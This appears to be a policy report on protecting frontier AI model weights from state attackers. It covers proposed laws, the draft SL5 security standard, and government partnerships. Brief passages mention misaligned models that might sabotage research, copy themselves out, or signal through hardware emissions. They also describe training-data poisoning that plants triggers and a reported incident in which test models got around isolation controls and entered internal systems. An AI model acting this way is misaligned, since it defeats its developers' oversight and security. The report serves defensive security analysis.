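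If RAND was right in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, nobody could have qualified for that work. The government would have had to make exceptions or do without frontier models for its most sensitive data. Mitch and colleagues warned that overly strict terms could drive developers away. When they wrote, agencies could already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, although the approval did not require developers to apply the full set of controls to their own systems.

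FASSO's weakness is its lack of power over members that ignore the rules. The electricity industry's consortium had the same problem before 2005, and a later government review found that its cybersecurity standards still fell short of recognised best practice. But developers know which measures would disrupt their work for little benefit, and a consortium might find cheaper defences that are just as good.

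These ratings are reasoned predictions. There is little public information about how secure companies became under the older regimes, and the researchers said they could not tell which approach produces the best security. They interviewed few current employees of AI companies. SAFE-AI's "high" rating also assumes that inspectors can enforce a standard for defending against nation-states, and the older regimes provide limited evidence that they can.

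### What older regimes suggest about outcome-based rules

The best argument for an outcome-based rule is that companies differ. Mitch and colleagues gave the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A required perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locking and guarding the building would cost less and protect the chemicals better. A developer that serves millions of customers and one that only does research might need very different defences against the same spies. An outcome-based rule also lets both adopt a new defence as soon as it proves useful.

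SAFE-AI is structured like the former US programme for chemical plants. That programme covered any facility that held more than a certain quantity of a dangerous chemical. The facility wrote its own plan for meeting 18 required outcomes, and officials worked with it on the details. SAFE-AI uses compute instead of chemical quantity to decide who is covered. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, whereas the danger from a tonne of chlorine stays the same.

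Inspectors also have to make a partly subjective judgement about how much security is enough. This would be harder under SAFE-AI than at a chemical plant, because RAND's experts disagreed about whether even the strongest measures would seriously hinder a top state attacker. Two competent inspectors could read Larkfield's plan and reach opposite conclusions, so Larkfield would have good grounds to challenge a failing verdict.

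The burden can be heavy, as in American health care, where rules on patient data combine fixed and flexible requirements. Small providers struggled to produce the risk assessments that the flexible requirements called for. The regulator at first relied mainly on companies' self-assessments, but found widespread violations when it audited a sample. It oversees more than a million organisations, and its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023. An AI regulator would have a much easier task in the top tier, where it might inspect a handful of developers in person, but yearly audits of every Tier 2 developer could leave it short of staff too.

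Fixed rules are a burden too. Small firms complained that the detailed requirements for defence contractors kept them out of the market, and some gave up on defence work. Clear wording did not guarantee compliance either. After the poor results of its 2019 audits, the Defense Department began requiring outside assessments for many contractors. The health and defence cases both suggest that independent checks matter at least as much as how the rule is written. This is a reason to doubt SAFE-AI's reliance on self-certification in Tier 3.

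Mitch and colleagues feared that SAFE-AI could encourage box-ticking, a criticism usually made of fixed rules, because developers might resent government rules and do only the minimum. An approved security plan can also turn into a checklist. Once the institute has accepted Larkfield's plan, Larkfield's safest legal course is to follow it, even if attackers have found a way around it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) addressed this danger in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed independent audits of AI developers. They warned that an accurate finding about an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks, and proposed that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They also defined four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best. They wanted the leading developers to move soon to the second, which gives auditors more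 confidential information and relies less on the company's word. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception. Government inspectors would have legal powers that private auditors lack, but would face many of the same technical limits.

The evidence favours SAFE-AI's baseline more than its nation-state standard. The chemical programme was meant to stop theft and sabotage at physical sites. The US government chose detailed procedures to protect classified information at private contractors, where foreign spies are an obvious concern. This may have been sensible, since the government knew more about the spies than the contractors did and didn't want any contractor to have weak security. A regulator could do something similar for AI by adding each defence that proves effective against states to the baseline and keeping the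 outcome-based standard for unsolved problems.

### An OC4 floor for internal models

The proposal in *Closing the AI Security Gap* to defend the riskiest internal models against OC4 attackers would apply to any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public one, regardless of compute. The essay proposed that the leading companies jointly promise this in their safety frameworks. Besides the research versions already mentioned, it could cover permissive versions for trusted specialists and models that help build other models.

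Each company would keep an inventory of its internal models and screen all of them automatically. For each of the riskier models, the company would then consider what a thief could do with it, which company systems it can reach, and how it differs from the version it came from.

This would catch models that SAFE-AI misses. Suppose Larkfield has a public model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. To learn how much harm a malicious user could do with it, Larkfield makes a copy, removes the safeguards and trains it further on biological data, using another 10²³ operations. This barely changes the total, so the copy stays in SAFE-AI's Tier 2. But the copy is more dangerous than the public model, so the OC4 floor would apply.

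The floor also has a gap, because it compares each internal model with the company's most advanced public one. If Larkfield keeps a powerful new model internal, it must protect the weights from OC4 attackers. If it then sells access to that model online, the model becomes its most advanced public one and the rule no longer covers it, although the weights are just as valuable to a spy. The essay presented internal models as a minimum starting point, on which companies could try out stronger security before extending it. A threshold based on what a model can do, as in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, would close the gap sooner.

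Companies could adopt the floor without waiting for Congress, and some of the work has begun. The essay noted that Anthropic already let only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, although it did this through its network, and SL4 requires hardware limits. But each company would judge its own models, and nobody could fine it for breaking its promise. The essay also called for technical and financial help from the US government, which suggests that its author doubted that companies could reach the goal alone.

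Congress has not enacted SAFE-AI, and no developer appears to have adopted the OC4 floor. OpenAI's extra safeguards for models with a "Critical" ability come closest, but they don't cover less capable internal models and don't specify an attacker.

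## The Security Level 5 standard for the strongest state attackers

In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet reach SL5, its level for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states. Two efforts have since tried to make SL5 achievable: a proposal for a national programme and a draft standard that lists what a developer would need to build.

### A national sprint and a private task force

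Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed in 2025 that the White House coordinate two to three years of work across federal agencies. Nevo had led the RAND study that defined SL5. The plan had five parts:

- Hardware: the government would share anti-tampering technology with chip makers, pay for research on more secure AI chips and trace where their components come from.
- Software: the NSA would teach developers better ways to audit their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would look for ways to rewrite insecure programs and to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended.
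- Personnel: federal agencies would design background checks for people with sensitive access, which might require exceptions to employment law.
- Facilities: after a feasibility study and some small pilot sites, the government would own full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
- Cross-asset support: intelligence agencies would warn developers about threats and stage a realistic attack on important AI systems every quarter.

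Nevo thought companies would not do this alone, partly because some attacks would cost them nothing. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in an American model to use in a future war, the developer would lose no profit in peacetime.

The goal was "optionality", meaning that the country would develop the tools for SL5 but would not have to deploy them all, so the programme itself would not slow AI development. The pilot sites would run trained models but not train new ones, and could take in a model that was found after training to need much better protection.

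A smaller, private effort began in March 2025, when the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, set up the SL5 Task Force with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), more than 100 people took part, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force also aims to give American developers an option, and its mission, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to let them activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so.

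The option to activate SL5 only helps a developer that uses it in time. If activation takes six months, the developer has to decide six months before a state is ready to steal its model, and it may have no warning. The task force leaves that decision to each developer.

### The attacker and its targets

In March 2026, the task force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), marked as a preliminary draft. It takes its definition of the attacker directly from RAND's OC5 category, which covers operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state infrastructure.

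The task force chose the attacker that developers must stop, but the standard applies only to "covered models", which are those that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, could set its threshold just above its best model, and the standard would then cover none of its models.

Once a model is covered, the standard protects much more than its weights. It protects research and software that could help a rival build something comparable. It also protects the data that goes into the model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. The standard aims to keep all of these secret, intact and available, so it covers sabotage as well as theft.

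Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, had explained the concern about sabotage the year before in a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She argued that foreign attacks would still matter if China caught up with American developers and had no need to steal from them. If two rivals were close to automating AI research, each would have a strong reason to damage the other's systems, since a delay of weeks or months might decide which one led. This is speculative, because nobody knows how quickly automated research would speed up or how long a developer would take to recover. But a developer that takes the risk of sabotage seriously needs defences against tampering as well as theft.

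### Filling in the blanks of a federal catalogue

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already follow. Many of the controls leave details for the organisation to decide. For example, one requires entrances with two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the rooms that hold SL5 systems. It also adds guidance on applying each control to AI. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 would change.

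Version 0.1 has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and personnel security. Ten of the controls mostly refer to existing NIST guidance on supply chains. The newer material covers networks, buildings, AI chips and staff.

The standard's basic design is a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the systems that read the weights directly sit in smaller isolated areas called "Weight Enclaves". All equipment on the network is in "Red Zones", rooms built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material.

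The facilities control, PE-19(1), covers eavesdropping on the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off and the changes it causes in the current on its power line. A skilled spy can recover data from both. Under the catalogue, organisations should follow national policy on such emissions. For SL5, Red Zones need radio shielding and their own power conditioning, which builders should include from the start as far as practicable. The racks that hold covered models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The task force is still unsure whether the racks need that much shielding.

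The hardware control, SC-49, deals with an intruder who has taken over a server. An AI chip depends on its server for data and instructions, and it has to hold the weights unencrypted while it computes with them. The catalogue calls for a hardware barrier between two parts of a system, which the overlay specifies as the AI chip and the server. The chip must be able to block the server from accessing its memory, and even someone with full control of the server must be unable to override the block. Under another control, SA-4, developers must write this requirement into their purchase contracts before the chip maker finishes the design. Larkfield couldn't meet the requirement using Nvidia's Blackwell chips as Thiergart and colleagues described them, because the chips' memory isolation relies partly on the server's processor.

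The staff control, PE-2(3), deals with insiders. The task force created five sensitivity levels for employees, as a private substitute for government clearances. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Under another control, PS-3, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's. People at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed, and the company rescreens people at the top level every 13 months.

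The two-person rule works much better when few people hold the top clearance. Suppose a state has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of recruiting any given employee, independently of the others. If 40 people at Larkfield hold the clearance, the state has an 87% chance of recruiting at least one of them and a 60% chance of recruiting at least two. If only 10 people hold it, the chances fall to 40% and 9%. The two recruits would still need to be in the room together, so the rule is somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

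The draft makes it hard to keep the number of people with the top clearance low. Researchers may work on the network from ordinary cities, but every place with access to it must be a Red Zone. Read literally, this means every researcher at a terminal needs either the top clearance or a constant escort who has it. If 400 people at Larkfield did research on the network, the company would have to clear most of them, which would weaken the two-person rule, or assign many escorts.

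The law also limits vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explained that California law lets job applicants request a copy of certain background reports. A witness told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and the task force had not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged that private vetting is inherently limited and that developers may need the government's help.

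### Why buildings and chips come first

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre or a security feature to a chip already in production. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which the task force plans to add in later versions. A developer that met all 43 controls in version 0.1 would therefore still be some way from SL5.

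The target of 2028 or 2029 comes from forecasts about automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cited OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. They expected such models to earn more for their developers through internal research than through sales to customers, which helps explain why their design cuts the network off from the internet. A developer that sold online access to a covered model would break the design's central rule.

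The task force's target may still be too late. One year from the January 2026 remark is early 2027, and the target's earliest date is about a year after that. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned that SL5 would probably arrive too late if developers stayed on their current path.

The task force also postponed measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. It regards such models as a kind of insider and expects defences against spies to help with them. Some of these defences clearly would help. A limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model is trying to send out the weights, and the shielded racks would hinder a model that tried to signal through radio emissions from its hardware.

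But a model can't be vetted or escorted like an employee, and under this design it would do much of the research. The draft lets covered models write and run their own experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, using code that has not had full human review. This makes the gap more serious than it would be in a standard for human researchers. Thiergart said in 2025 that no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, only delay its escape.

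### Whether the controls would stop the attacker

Completing a list of controls shows that a developer has done what experts think necessary, but not that it has done enough. The task force expects the listed measures to be inadequate for at least one threat. Developers must screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but Thiergart and colleagues wrote that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Their standard requires developers to hold the data in a separate area, have people review suspicious items, and invest in detection research, but Larkfield could do all of this and still train on poisoned data.

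The limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend on catching the attacker. Suppose Larkfield wants the theft of its two terabytes of weights to take ten years, and assumes a thief could compress them to a tenth of that size. It can then let 20 gigabytes leave the enclave each year, or about 630 bytes a second. If the hardware enforces the limit, an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave still can't send the weights out over the network any faster. An inspector could check this with a measuring device and some arithmetic. The limit wouldn't help against a thief who carries out a storage drive or wants only a training method.

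Mathematical proof could provide similar evidence about other parts of a system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models. It uses formal methods, which prove that a component behaves as specified, and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND considered such centres possible with established technology, and was more hopeful than in its 2024 report. However, the design requires fixed software, limited connections and tight restrictions on who can enter, so RAND recommended it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that changes its code every day needs the more flexible network in the task force's standard, which is much harder to prove secure. Proofs about components also cannot rule out human threats, such as a guard who has taken a bribe.

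The other way to gather evidence is to attack the system. Nevo wanted the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to do this with secret software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. These tests would probably find weaknesses that no list anticipates. But four failed attacks in a year would prove little, because an attack's true chance of success could still be slightly above 50%, at 95% confidence.

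A regulator that adopted the standard would therefore need to ask for more than a completed list. It could require the developer to argue in writing that each route to the weights is secure, to support those arguments with measurement or proof where possible, and to state which of them depend on judgement.

### The cost in research speed

The same limit that protects the weights could slow research considerably. At 630 bytes a second, the models in Larkfield's enclave could together send out roughly 100 words of plain text a second. That is plenty for a few people reading answers, but very little for thousands of AI agents running experiments. Thiergart and colleagues suggested removing the models' intermediate reasoning before sending out their answers, or sending only a plan for each experiment and letting weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. Larkfield could also raise the limit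 by accepting that the weights could be stolen sooner. If it accepted a theft time of one year, for example, it could send out ten times as much.

Other rules would slow people down directly. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code must first pass tests and be digitally signed. This would be particularly hard on people who study a model's inner workings, since they need direct access to the weights and often work through a series of small experiments. Each enclave must also fit within a single facility, and any transfer above the data limit must go on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The task force hoped to relax this rule if someone could show that a long-distance link was secure against states.

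Thiergart was aware of these problems from the start, and warned in the 2025 talk that the strict division of knowledge common in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", that official clearances take too long, and that engineers would refuse to move to the desert to be near a data centre. The private clearance levels and remote offices were meant to avoid these problems. Whether they succeed is unknown, because the task force has not published a measurement of how much slower research would be, though it plans to produce one. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a profile from a research training programme, lists the productivity of researchers behind an air gap among the things the team wants to test.

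How much the standard slows research strongly affects whether developers will adopt it. A developer that lost 5% of its research speed might accept the loss to protect its work. If it lost half, it would probably fall behind its competitors unless they adopted the same standard.

### Who would certify it

Government rules for secure rooms require official accreditation, but the draft SL5 standard has the developer certify itself, through its chief security officer or a site security manager. An employee in that position may be under pressure to approve a facility that has already cost billions. The Defense Department had poor results when it let contractors vouch for their own compliance with much simpler controls.

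Thiergart and colleagues listed as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They had practical reasons for starting with self-certification, since no agency currently accredits private AI facilities against SL5 and a company can't order one to begin. But outsiders would have little reason to believe a developer's own announcement that it had reached SL5. An independent assessor with security clearances would be more credible, even without a regulator's legal powers.

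### Which developers took part

The contributors credited in the standard include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; three other Anthropic employees; a former security chief of Google DeepMind; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. According to the acknowledgements, the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the document. The acknowledgements credit individuals, so they do not commit any of the companies to the standard.

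No developer appears to have committed to SL5. The highest RAND level in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks is roughly SL4. Anthropic has set more detailed goals for its research on stopping the best-resourced attackers, but these do not commit it to SL5. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's view that some commitments make sense only when other companies match them. If Anthropic applies this view to SL5, it is unlikely to adopt the standard alone.

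MATS says the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, but does not name them. Thiergart now heads Security Level 5, an organisation founded to continue the work. A working prototype would show much more clearly than the draft whether researchers can do their jobs under these rules, but it would take a serious attack to show whether the rules keep a state out.

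The federal government has heard the proposal but has not adopted it. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security included Thiergart's presentation of the overlay and one by Luis Cosio on AI705, which adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. The workshop also covered a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the SL5 draft is one of several candidates. The task force hopes to work with NIST and developers on voluntary industry standards.

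In 2025 Thiergart suggested that governments could encourage developers to reach SL4 or SL5 by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. These incentives might persuade a developer to include shielding in a planned data centre, which is much cheaper than rebuilding later. They would also give the government a reason to check the work, since a developer that certified itself could claim the benefit without reaching the required level.

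## Whether developers can stop top state attackers without government

The SL5 task force wrote its draft for private companies, though it acknowledged that they might need the government's help with vetting. Many people who work on AI security go further and argue that no company can stop a top state attacker alone. If they are right, no developer could comply on its own with a law that required it to stop such an attacker, however much it spent.

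### The argument, step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. The most capable states have attack methods that are years ahead of public knowledge.
2. Stopping them takes intelligence about their plans, deep vetting of staff, counterintelligence and realistic testing, all of which companies lack.
3. Governments have these things.
4. A company therefore needs government help to comply with a rule that names such a state.

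The evidence for secret methods is mostly historical, because outsiders learn of a method only after it stops being secret. RAND collected many examples of attacks that states had developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them. To indicate the resources involved, it also noted that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Organisations of that size can fund a lot of research, though these numbers don't prove that they have a technical lead.

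A developer can sometimes stop an attack without knowing the method. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data works even against unknown tools. AI may also have narrowed the states' lead in finding software flaws. In May 2025 Thiergart called it a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A year later Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. A developer can use such a model to search its own systems for flaws before an attacker does, but this helps much less against a planted employee or a doctored chip.

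Companies can also gain some of the expertise they lack by hiring people who have dealt with state attackers, as SL4 requires. Microsoft and Google already have in-house teams that test their systems by attacking them. But a company cannot search classified files for a job applicant's name, intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages or arrest its agents.

Vetting shows how much this information could matter. Suppose two of Larkfield's 2,000 employees secretly work for a foreign service. (All figures here are invented.) A private background check catches 20% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest people, so it would flag about 100 innocent employees and probably miss both spies. A check against intelligence files catches 50% of spies and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest people, so it would flag about ten innocent employees and, on average, one spy. Larkfield could investigate 11 people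 properly, but it would probably still have a spy on its staff.

Governments have the capabilities in the third step, but these have not always protected their own secrets. RAND listed several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017, for example, WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. Even if developers need government help, it might therefore not be enough to stop an OC5 operation.

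### Who says companies need help

The best-known version of this claim is RAND's 2024 view that SL5 would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It was more cautious than some later advocates, saying that help was "likely" to be necessary for completing all the SL5 measures, not that every measure depended on it. Thiergart likewise argued that SL5 requires industry and government to work together, but that SL4 and below do not.

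Developers have asked governments for help but have not said that they would fail without it. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for faster security clearances and "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies", as Mitch and colleagues reported. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. That requirement would not be tied to particular attackers unless the government also specified which attackers the systems must withstand.

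Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief AI officer, made the broader claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but security and public trust require collaboration with the government. ARI, an American advocacy group, argued that no single company can defend against weaknesses that span companies and infrastructure, and wanted the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure.

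*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued in November that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This is a claim about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on what companies can do. Even if Larkfield could stop every spy by itself, the public would have an interest in whether it chose to. Larkfield might also need the NSA's help and still be the right party to decide when to ask for it.

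### How secure developers are now

Developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders must rely on estimates. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* criticised leading AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of major defence projects. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4, while others were much further behind. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also put most of them at SL2 or SL3 and said that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate of roughly SL3.

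Rosen and Covino were more pessimistic in *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo. They wrote that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. Their claim suggests that many companies had not reached SL3, the level at which a company should be able to stop most criminal groups.

Thiergart's estimate is a personal judgement. The other SL2 and SL3 estimates roughly agree with it, but that is weak confirmation, because people in a small field may be relying on the same conversations with the same security teams. If the estimates are even roughly right, though, most developers are at least one full level below the point where Thiergart says they start to need the government.

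### What companies could do alone

A state has no reason to use its best methods on a company that it can steal from with ordinary ones. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes another basic failure. During tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its internal research systems. Better isolation and closer monitoring of downloads would help against failures like these, and neither requires classified intelligence.

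Reaching SL4 would be worthwhile even if top states could still get in. The most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations. If Larkfield can stop most OC4 operations, a state that wants its weights will probably have to use an OC5 operation and give up some other target. That may not deter a state that wants the model badly enough, but it would protect Larkfield from many less determined attempts.

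The need for government help is therefore a poor reason to stop at SL3, though it does mean a legal duty should be worded carefully. A law could require Larkfield to stop most OC4 operations by itself. For OC5, it could require Larkfield to let government testers in, fix what they find within a set time, and act on warnings about particular states. Larkfield could meet these requirements, and a regulator could check whether it had. If a top state still stole the weights, a court could ask whether Larkfield had met them without deciding whether anyone could have stopped the theft.

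### The experts who doubt it

Some of RAND's interviewees thought SL3 is enough against every attacker, which would mean companies could manage without the government. Others thought nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case government help would be largely wasted. Partnership with the government is therefore worthwhile only if both groups are wrong, or if making a theft slower and more expensive is valuable in itself.

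According to RAND, the interviewees' opinions varied particularly widely on eavesdropping through a machine's physical emissions and on whether attackers have large stocks of unknown software flaws. These are the kinds of attack for which government knowledge should matter most. The experts also found it easier to agree on what a benchmark should include than on which measures contributed most to security. A government that wanted to help would therefore have trouble knowing where to start, unless its classified evidence settled some of these disputes.

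The same uncertainty applies to the claim that companies cannot stop top state attackers on their own. RAND's more hopeful 2026 design covers only facilities that run finished models, so it remains unclear whether companies that train new models could stop these attackers without government.

### What a partnership could provide

A 2025 study by Mitch and colleagues described a voluntary option in which the government would help developers without regulating them. It received a low rating for security because it would improve only certain areas, and only at companies that chose to take part. But the government could provide the same kinds of help alongside a legal requirement.

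The government could give developers **intelligence** about which states are targeting them, how those states' current campaigns work, and which internet addresses or malicious programs to look for. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that agencies share too much about addresses and programs, which companies can often find themselves, and too little about whether states are targeting them. Under a rule that depends on which attackers a developer expects, like the EU's code of practice, the developer most needs to know whether states are targeting it.

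An intelligence agency could share a secret warning by writing a "tearline", a short version that leaves out how it got the information. A lead agency would pass this to developers, who would search their networks and report back, even if they found nothing. The lead agency would then combine the answers, remove the companies' names and send the results to the developers. A fuller briefing would require a secure room and people with security clearances, and they could not tell most of their colleagues what they had learned.

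More information isn't always useful. In a 2019 survey of companies that used threat intelligence, at most 18% named a government sharing programme as their main source. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggested that developers begin by telling the government what they need, and that a single agency handle the relationship.

For **vetting**, Mitch and colleagues offered three models:

| Model | What the government would do | Main limitation |
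|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Investigate researchers fully and keep monitoring them | Only US citizens qualify |
| Tailored investigation | Check for particular risks, such as ties to foreign intelligence, and share the findings | Needs new legal authority |
| Name screening | Compare names with security databases and return a pass or fail | Old or incomplete records can flag innocent people |

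Name screening under the former chemical plant programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to plants. This shows that screening can find people on existing lists, but it is little evidence of whether screening can catch a spy whom no agency has noticed or someone bribed after being screened.

Developers could also volunteer for the kind of government testing that SAFE-AI would require. Companies may hesitate because the tests could expose trade secrets and customers' data, or reveal weaknesses that lead to stricter regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggested starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the testers work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises would build trust, but they are a weaker test of whether the defenders would notice a real intruder.

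Governments do not have all the relevant expertise either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, proposed that intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure while private machine learning security companies try to poison the models. Poisoning means planting material in the training data that makes a model misbehave, often only when its input contains a certain trigger. They cited research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a trigger in models of very different sizes. An intelligence agency experienced in breaking into networks may know little about finding those documents.

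The most ambitious help governments could give is to provide **facilities**. Nevo proposed government-owned data centres, while Rosen and Covino suggested a small pilot for running models securely, which would show what the strongest measures cost. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* examined the Department of Energy's laboratories, which already work with frontier developers and are central to the American nuclear deterrent. It described opportunities to strengthen defence research and make intellectual property harder to steal, but noted the security implications of tying private companies to such sensitive institutions.

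Some cooperation is already under way. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told agencies to help guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). On 8 December the NSA said that it was working with AI companies against foreign services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In its statement, the agency did not name the companies or describe the help they received.

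### Secrecy and divided loyalties

Secrecy makes partnership hard for outsiders to judge. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and companies were developing safety measures in secret, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In October the administration still had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published account of Larkfield's weaknesses would help the spies. Even a longstanding critic of government secrecy, writing in War on the Rocks (2025), argued that transparency has limits as an answer to urgent threats such as Chinese espionage. But a legislature could publish the attacker category and the number of failed tests while keeping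 the details classified.

An agency that helps a developer may struggle to judge it. If the NSA designs part of Larkfield's defence and then inspects it, a failing grade would reflect badly on the NSA. Larkfield would also be less candid with an agency that could fine it. Intelligence agencies have a further conflict because they use unknown software flaws to spy on other countries. Telling Larkfield about a flaw helps protect its weights but makes others more likely to learn of the flaw and fix it. Having one agency give advice and another enforce the law would deal with the first two problems, but not the conflict over software flaws.

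### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of trust so far has been a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of defence work. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observed that the dispute raised the wider question of when a government would decide that a developer is too important to leave in private hands.

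In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

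The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Larkfield needs to be able to change, restrict or shut off a model to keep a spy from tampering with it or using a stolen login. The Pentagon reasonably worries about a supplier that could do the same to a system soldiers depend on, but a government that treats this control as a threat cannot easily demand that developers strengthen it to protect their models.

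The dispute also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they share. A full government test would leave officials with a map of Larkfield's network, and vetting would give them personal details about its staff. Larkfield might worry that officials would use this material against it in a later disagreement about military contracts. The government has other ways to put pressure on developers. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

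Cooperation may still be possible. The designation concerns what the Pentagon buys, and a developer that loses a customer can still want warnings about Chinese spies. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a developer in Anthropic's position would be taking security advice from part of the organisation that had labelled it a risk. Congress could make cooperation easier by barring agencies from using what they learn in security tests for procurement decisions or unrelated investigations, and by letting developers sue if an agency breaks that rule.

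## Bills and defence legislation in the US Congress

Experts disagree about which levels of security need the government's help. In June 2025, four members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to answer that question. The bill also describes the attackers of concern, but it places duties only on the NSA. The later bills that would bind developers mostly regulate what a model can do and when a company may release it, and they let a regulator or the developer decide which attackers to defend against.

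### A playbook from the NSA

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. The bill defines the thieves as "nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft".

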